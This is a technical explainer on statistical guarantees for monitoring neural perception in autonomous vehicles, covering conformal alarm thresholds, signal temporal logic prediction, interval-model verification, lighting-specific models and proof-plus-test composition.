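Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, allow the algorithm to use any rule and as much data as each pair of familiar and unfamiliar distributions requires. Detection is still unlearnable if the only assumption is that the two distributions don't overlap. It becomes learnable if every unfamiliar input is more than a fixed distance τ from every familiar one. The monitor can then accept any input within τ of a training example and reject the rest. It never accepts an unfamiliar input, and it raises fewer false alarms as the training data cover more of the familiar distribution.

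The amount of data needed depends on how many numbers describe an image. Suppose there are four, each divided into ten steps. This gives 10,000 cells, and we assume that two images in the same cell are never more than τ apart. With n training images, the expected share of familiar images that fall in cells without a training example is at most 10,000 / (2.718 · n), so about 370,000 images keep the average false-alarm rate below 1%. With twenty numbers there are 10²⁰ cells, and the same calculation gives about 4 × 10²¹ images. The fixed distance is also doubtful for driving, because a wheelchair user who fills 0.1% of an image adds very little to its distance from an image of an empty street.

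These theorems show only that no algorithm comes with a guarantee for every possible kind of unfamiliar input. A particular monitor may still work in a particular operational design domain (ODD). Restricting the ODD reduces the number of familiar images that the training data have to cover, but it helps with unfamiliar ones only if it also limits what can appear, as the walls of a parking garage do. The theorems don't apply to monitors that check written limits, compare two sensors or learn from known failures.

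### An alarm threshold from 199 failures

Engineers can get a guarantee if they ask only about failures like those they have already found. Conformal prediction, the method behind the threshold calibration in the taxiing study by Chakraborty and colleagues, provides one using nothing but the order of the monitor's scores:

1. Engineers collect 199 failures of the detector in tests, each from a separate, randomly drawn encounter, and record the monitor's score for each.
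2. They sort the scores and set the alarm threshold at the 10th lowest.
3. On the road, the monitor raises an alarm when the score is at or above the threshold.

Consider a new failure from the same source. Nothing distinguishes it from the other 199, so its score is equally likely to take any of the 200 places in the combined order. The monitor misses the failure only if its score is among the ten lowest, so

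P(no alarm | failure) ≤ 10 / 200 = 5%.

If the threshold is the k-th lowest score among n failures, the bound is k / (n + 1) for any monitor and any network. A bound of 5% requires at least 19 failures, 1% requires 99, and 0.01% requires 9,999, which are hard to collect if the detector rarely fails.

The 5% is an average over the sets of 199 failures that the engineers might have drawn. If the scores vary continuously, about one such set in twenty gives a threshold that misses more than 7.8% of failures. Engineers who want to be at least 95% confident that their threshold misses no more than 5% of failures should use the fifth-lowest score instead of the tenth-lowest.

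The guarantee is also an average over kinds of failure. A separate 5% bound for a rare kind, such as missed wheelchair users, requires at least 19 failures of that kind.

The bound doesn't cover false alarms, so engineers need a second calibration to limit them, using images that the detector handled correctly. If the threshold that limits false alarms is higher than the one that limits misses, this monitor cannot meet both targets.

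The argument about equal places does not hold for successive video frames, because they are not independent. Engineers should instead record one score per encounter, such as the monitor's highest score while there was still time to brake. With that score, the guarantee also covers timeliness, because an alarm that comes too late counts as a miss.

The hardest condition to meet is that failures on the road come from the same distribution as the test failures. Failures found by a steered search or in an unrealistic simulator don't meet it, and retraining the detector invalidates the 199 failures collected earlier. In the taxiing study, a change in the time of day was enough to cause a shortfall.

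### Predicting whether a drive will violate a requirement

*Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification* (Lindemann, Qin and colleagues, 2023) applies the same ranking argument to requirements that extend over time, such as "stay in the lane for the rest of the bend", written in signal temporal logic. A threshold on single failures does not show whether a system will meet such requirements.

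A learned predictor continues the current drive into the future. The monitor then computes the robustness score ρ̂ of the predicted drive, which is positive if the drive meets the requirement. The true score ρ becomes known only later. For each of n recorded drives, engineers calculate how optimistic the prediction was,

R = ρ̂ − ρ,

and sort these values from smallest to largest. For an allowed error δ, they take C to be the value at position ⌈(n + 1)(1 − δ)⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up. For a new drive from the same distribution,

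P(ρ̂ − ρ ≤ C) ≥ 1 − δ.

The monitor clears the drive if ρ̂ > C and raises an alarm otherwise. For example, if C is 0.4 metres and the car is predicted to stay 0.3 metres inside its limit, the monitor raises an alarm, because an error of 0.4 metres would put the car outside it.

Lindemann and colleagues tested this in the CARLA simulator on two neural lane-keeping controllers in a long left turn. The car had to stay within 2.25 metres of the lane centre after the first ten seconds. For each controller, they used 700 drives to train the predictor, 200 to calibrate C with δ = 5%, and 100 for testing. The prediction error stayed within C in 95 of the 100 test drives for both controllers. The monitor wrongly cleared one drive with the first controller and none with the second.

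The guarantee limits the probability that a drive is both unsafe and cleared by the monitor. Unlike the threshold from 199 failures, it does not limit the share of unsafe drives that the monitor misses. If only 2% of drives violate the requirement, a monitor that never raised an alarm would satisfy a 5% limit. For rare failures, engineers therefore have to choose a limit δ far below the failure rate, and a δ of 0.01% requires at least 9,999 calibration drives.

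The guarantee also applies to only one prediction at one chosen moment. A car that checks ten times a second makes 600 predictions in a minute, and the chance of at least one error can grow with each prediction. To cover them all, engineers can calibrate on the largest value of R in each drive, which makes C larger and alarms more frequent.

A second version of the method shows which part of a requirement is at risk of being violated. It puts a margin of error around every predicted state and evaluates the requirement for the worst states within those margins. If it predicts H steps ahead, each margin may fail with a probability of at most δ/H. Lindemann and colleagues used this version for a simulated F-16 that had to stay above 750 metres for the next 200 steps, or two seconds. At δ = 5%, each margin may fail with a probability of at most 0.025%, so calibration needs at least 3,999 flights.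 They had 5,680, so the margin at each step was the largest calibration error at that step. All 100 test flights were consistent with the guarantee, but the robustness estimates were more cautious than those of the direct version. The 200 drives in CARLA were too few for this version.

The method treats the states observed so far as correct. In a car, these states come from perception, so a pedestrian the detector misses is absent from both the observed states and the prediction. Engineers could include perception errors in C by predicting from the detector's output and calculating the true ρ from the simulator's data. The margin would then depend on how realistic the simulated errors are.

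### Allowing for a difference between tests and road

Conformal guarantees can tolerate a difference between the distributions of data in calibration and in use if engineers can bound it. One measure of this difference is the total variation distance, the largest amount by which the probability of any event can differ between the two distributions. If this distance is at most ε, the probability of an error on the road is at most δ + ε. To keep the total at 5% with ε = 3%, Lindemann and colleagues' calibration would have to use δ = 2%, which would make C the 197th of the 200 values instead of the 191st.

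Another way is to limit how much more common any situation can be on the road than in the calibration data. If no situation is more than W times as common, the probability of an error is at most W times as high. With W = 2, the fifth-lowest of the 199 failure scores gives a bound of 2 × 5/200 = 5%. If engineers know the factor for each kind of situation, they can weight the calibration scores accordingly instead of assuming the worst case for all of them.

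Neither correction covers a kind of failure that the simulator cannot produce. For such a failure, W is infinite, and the failure's share of road failures counts fully towards ε. Estimating ε or W for failures requires a sample of failures from the road. Engineers can use ordinary drives to measure a change in the weather, but that doesn't show how the mix of detector failures has changed.

### Verifying with a perception model and checking it in a new place

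A safety argument needs both a monitor's miss rate and the probability that the whole vehicle stays safe, given its perception errors. *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (Peper, Miao and colleagues, 2025) calculates this probability from a model of perception errors, then uses data from a new environment to check whether the model still applies.

They treat the controller and the physics as known and perception as a black box. The method has three steps.

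Engineers first build the model. They divide the possible states into tiles, such as "pedestrian between 20 and 25 metres away", and record what perception reports in each. Suppose that in 100 images from this tile, perception reports the right distance 90 times, too large a distance 8 times and no pedestrian twice. The model stores a 95% confidence interval for the miss rate, from 0.2% to 7.0%, instead of the 2% estimate. This makes it an interval Markov decision process, in which transition probabilities are given as ranges.

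In the second step, a model checker searches all these ranges for the most dangerous probabilities, such as a miss rate near 7%. It returns a lower bound, 1 − β, on the probability that the vehicle meets its requirement.

The third step uses new recordings with known true states from the place where the vehicle will operate. For each tile, Bayesian statistics give the probability that the new error rates lie inside the old intervals. For example, if perception now misses the pedestrian in 10 of 100 images, the probability that the true miss rate is still below 7% is only about 10%. Peper and colleagues call the overall probability 1 − γ. The combined guarantee is that, with confidence 1 − γ, the vehicle meets its requirement in the new environment with a probability of at least 1 − β.

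In the first case study, a simulated agent had to reach a goal in a square area without touching two walls, using noisy estimates of the goal's position. The model had 576 tiles with 200 estimates each. With 95% confidence intervals, the verified probability of success was 69% from the far corner and 84% from a start near the goal.

Peper and colleagues then checked four data sets from the original environment and ten from environments where the estimates had a constant offset. For this comparison, the verified probability of success was at least 58%.

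| Environment | Actual success rate | Confidence 1 − γ |
|---|---|---|
| Original, four data sets | 100% | 65% to 78% |
| Shifted, ten data sets | 2.5% to 50.5% | 0% |

The check separated the two groups perfectly, but separating them was easy because even the mildest shift tested halved the success rate. Peper and colleagues excluded smaller shifts because they couldn't tell whether the old guarantee still held there. In the original environment, the agent always succeeded, but the combined statement gives at most 78% confidence in a success rate of at least 58%.

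In the second study, a car in a valley has to build up speed to climb a hill, and a network estimates its position from noisy camera images. The verified probability of reaching the top was 99.91% from two published starting states. In both, the car starts close to the goal and at or near top speed, so the results provide little evidence about the harder part of the task.

The results depend strongly on how engineers draw the tiles. In a separate comparison for the first task, reducing the tile width from 1.0 to 0.75 raised the verified safety from 3.6% to 69.5%, and a width of 0.5 raised it to 99.98%. The agent was the same each time, so the low figures were due to a coarse model, not a dangerous agent. Wider confidence intervals make it more likely that a new environment fits the model, but they also lower the verified safety because the model checker has to account for worse cases.

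The reported confidences are medians over the tiles, so up to half of the tiles can fit worse, possibly including those in which crashes happen. Although the theorem covers only the most conservative version of the check, Peper and colleagues chose the median because tiles with few recordings would otherwise reduce the confidence to almost zero. The median is a sensible way to detect a changed environment, but the resulting percentage is not a proven confidence in the safety bound.

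For driving, the most questionable assumption is that perception errors are independent from one time step to the next. If a detector misses a pedestrian in 10% of images and the misses are independent, it misses the pedestrian in five consecutive images once in 100,000 times. If the misses come from glare that lasts a second, this can happen almost 10% of the time.

### Separate models for light and dark

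Engineers can reduce this problem by building a separate model for each persistent condition. Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025) did this for lighting in *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*. They studied a version of the taxiing network TaxiNet that sorted the aircraft's heading into one of three classes and was correct for 91.25% of bright images but only 53.87% of dark ones.

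For each lighting condition, they counted how often TaxiNet gave each output in each true state and built a Markov chain from the frequencies. They then calculated the probability that the aircraft strays more than 8 metres from the centreline or points more than 35 degrees away from it. The table covers 40 steps and assumes at least a 90% probability that the aircraft starts near the centreline and roughly parallel to it.

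| First 20 steps | Next 20 steps | Highest error probability |
|---|---|---|
| Bright | Bright | 3.0% |
| Bright | Dark | 32.3% |
| Dark | Bright | 36.8% |
| Dark | Dark | 55.1% |
| One model for all images | One model for all images | 30.7% |

The single model is far too pessimistic for a bright day and far too optimistic for a dark one because it mixes the lighting conditions at every step, whereas a real runway stays dark for a while.

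The separate models can also be combined in any order. If every 20-step segment adds an error probability of at most ε from the states in which the previous one can end, then k segments have a total error probability of at most

1 − (1 − ε)^k.

For bright segments alone, Watson and colleagues proved this with ε = 1% from suitable starting states, which gives an upper bound of 9.6% for ten segments. For any mixture of bright and dark segments, the lowest ε they report is 30.6%, and the bound reaches 84% after only five segments, which is valid but useless as evidence of safety. Results for a simulated model race car with lidar were similarly uneven, with a highest error probability over four segments of 6.9% for right turns and 33.8% for left turns. Watson and colleagues warn that these absolute figures come from very simplified models.

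Unlike Peper and colleagues, they treat the observed frequencies as exact, so the bounds don't allow for small samples. They also assume that the error probabilities depend only on the lighting condition and the tile. Yellow runway lines or glare within a "bright" segment would break that assumption.

### Proving the easy conditions and testing the rest

Testing perception in conditions that a proof already covers wastes effort. *ScenicProver* (Vin, Horowitz and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that combines proofs, assumptions and simulated tests into one probability. Engineers write a contract for each component, and the tool tracks the evidence for each.

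The main example is an automatic emergency brake with three distance sensors: a radar, a laser and a camera. The manufacturers guarantee that the radar is accurate if the car ahead is wide enough and that the laser is accurate if there is no rain or snow. The camera has no guarantee. The system uses the median of the three readings. When both guarantees apply, the median lies between two accurate readings or equals one of them, so it is accurate whatever the camera's reading is. This is the case in 35% of the scenes in the environment model. Those scenes need no testing, so the tool uses the whole simulation budget on the other 65%.

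To combine contracts for two components, the tool uses the rule

P(both hold) ≥ p₁ + p₂ − 1.

If perception is accurate with a probability of at least 95.6% and the brakes work as specified with a probability of at least 99%, the probability of both is at least 94.6%. After eight hours of simulation, the tool proved that the car kept its distance with a probability of at least 94.59%, compared with 91.55% without the manufacturers' guarantees, both with 99.8% confidence. In a second example, a drone flying along a wall in wind, the guarantees covered 53% of the scenes and raised the bound from 99.61% to 99.81%. This halves the remaining risk, about as expected when half of the scenes need no tests.

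Some of the proofs are hard to write. The researchers spent a long time writing those for the brake by hand in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The AI coding assistant Claude Code wrote those for the drone in a few minutes. Lean checks the proofs in both cases, so their validity doesn't depend on who wrote them.

The method assumes that all pieces of evidence are statistically independent, but this assumption hardly affects these numbers. Two bounds with 99.9% confidence each give 99.8% together, whether or not the calculation assumes independence. The manufacturers' guarantees matter much more, because nobody tested them here. The simulated sensors also add an error to the true distance, so no perception network processed an image. Vin and colleagues leave the gap between simulation and reality to future work.

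### Monitoring the assumptions of a proof

If a guarantee rests on assumptions, a monitor can check the assumptions instead of the images. Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues propose this in *Confidence Monitoring and Composition for Dynamic Assurance of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* for an underwater vehicle that follows a pipeline and avoids obstacles. The safety proof for the vehicle assumes, among other things, that it responds to commands as modelled, that distance errors are limited, and that the detector neither misses an obstacle nor reports one that isn't there. A monitor for each assumption estimates the probability that the assumption currently holds.

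Which assumptions matter depends on what the detector reports. If it reports an obstacle, the obstacle must be real and the reported distance accurate. The distance is irrelevant when it reports none, but it must not have missed an obstacle. Leaving out irrelevant assumptions keeps the combined confidence from being needlessly low. The paper's formula swaps the conditions on missed and phantom obstacles, which contradicts the paper's explanation.

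Combining the probabilities takes care, because one cloudy sonar image can break several assumptions at once. Suppose four assumptions hold with probabilities of 98%, 97%, 95% and 90%. If they are independent, all four hold with a probability of about 81%. If engineers don't know how the assumptions depend on each other, they can conclude only that this probability lies between 80% and 90%. If the proof guarantees safety whenever all four hold, the vehicle is safe with a probability of at least 80%. The true probability of safety can be much higher, because the vehicle often stays safe when an assumption fails.

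Ruchkin and colleagues present a plan without measured results. Their bound is only as reliable as the individual probabilities behind it. Engineers would have to calibrate these on data, again assuming that the data resemble conditions where the system is used. For a pedestrian detector, the most important assumption is that it has missed nobody, which is also the hardest assumption to monitor.

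The other guarantees also raise the question of whether a monitor could detect a broken assumption. These answers are judgements, since none of the studies tested them in a car.

| Guarantee | Assumption that carries it | Could a monitor detect a violation? |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold from 199 failures | Road failures come from the same source as the test failures | Changed images, often; a new kind of missed object, rarely |
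| Requirement on a whole drive (Lindemann and colleagues) | New drives follow the calibration distribution, and the current state is known | Poor predictions, yes; a wrong current state, only with another sensor |
| Verified perception model (Peper and colleagues) | Error rates in the new environment lie within the modelled intervals, with fresh errors at each step | Reliably only on recordings with known true states |
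| Separate lighting models (Watson and colleagues) | Lighting and position determine the error rates | A light sensor can select the right model but not notice a condition without one |
| Proofs plus tests (Vin and colleagues) | Sensors keep to their guaranteed accuracy in the stated conditions | Rain, yes; excessive errors, if the sensors disagree enough |

In the last case, the check follows from the guarantee. If radar and laser are each accurate to within 1 metre, their readings can differ by at most 2 metres. A larger difference proves that at least one guarantee has failed. If both sensors have the same error, however, their readings agree and the check misses it.

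Predictions are also easy to check, because the car can compare them with what it observes a few seconds later. If at most 5% of predictions should be too optimistic by more than C, then 80 such errors in 1,000 separate drives would be strong evidence that the calibration no longer applies. But the later observation also comes from the perception module, so a pedestrian it never detects affects neither the prediction nor the comparison.
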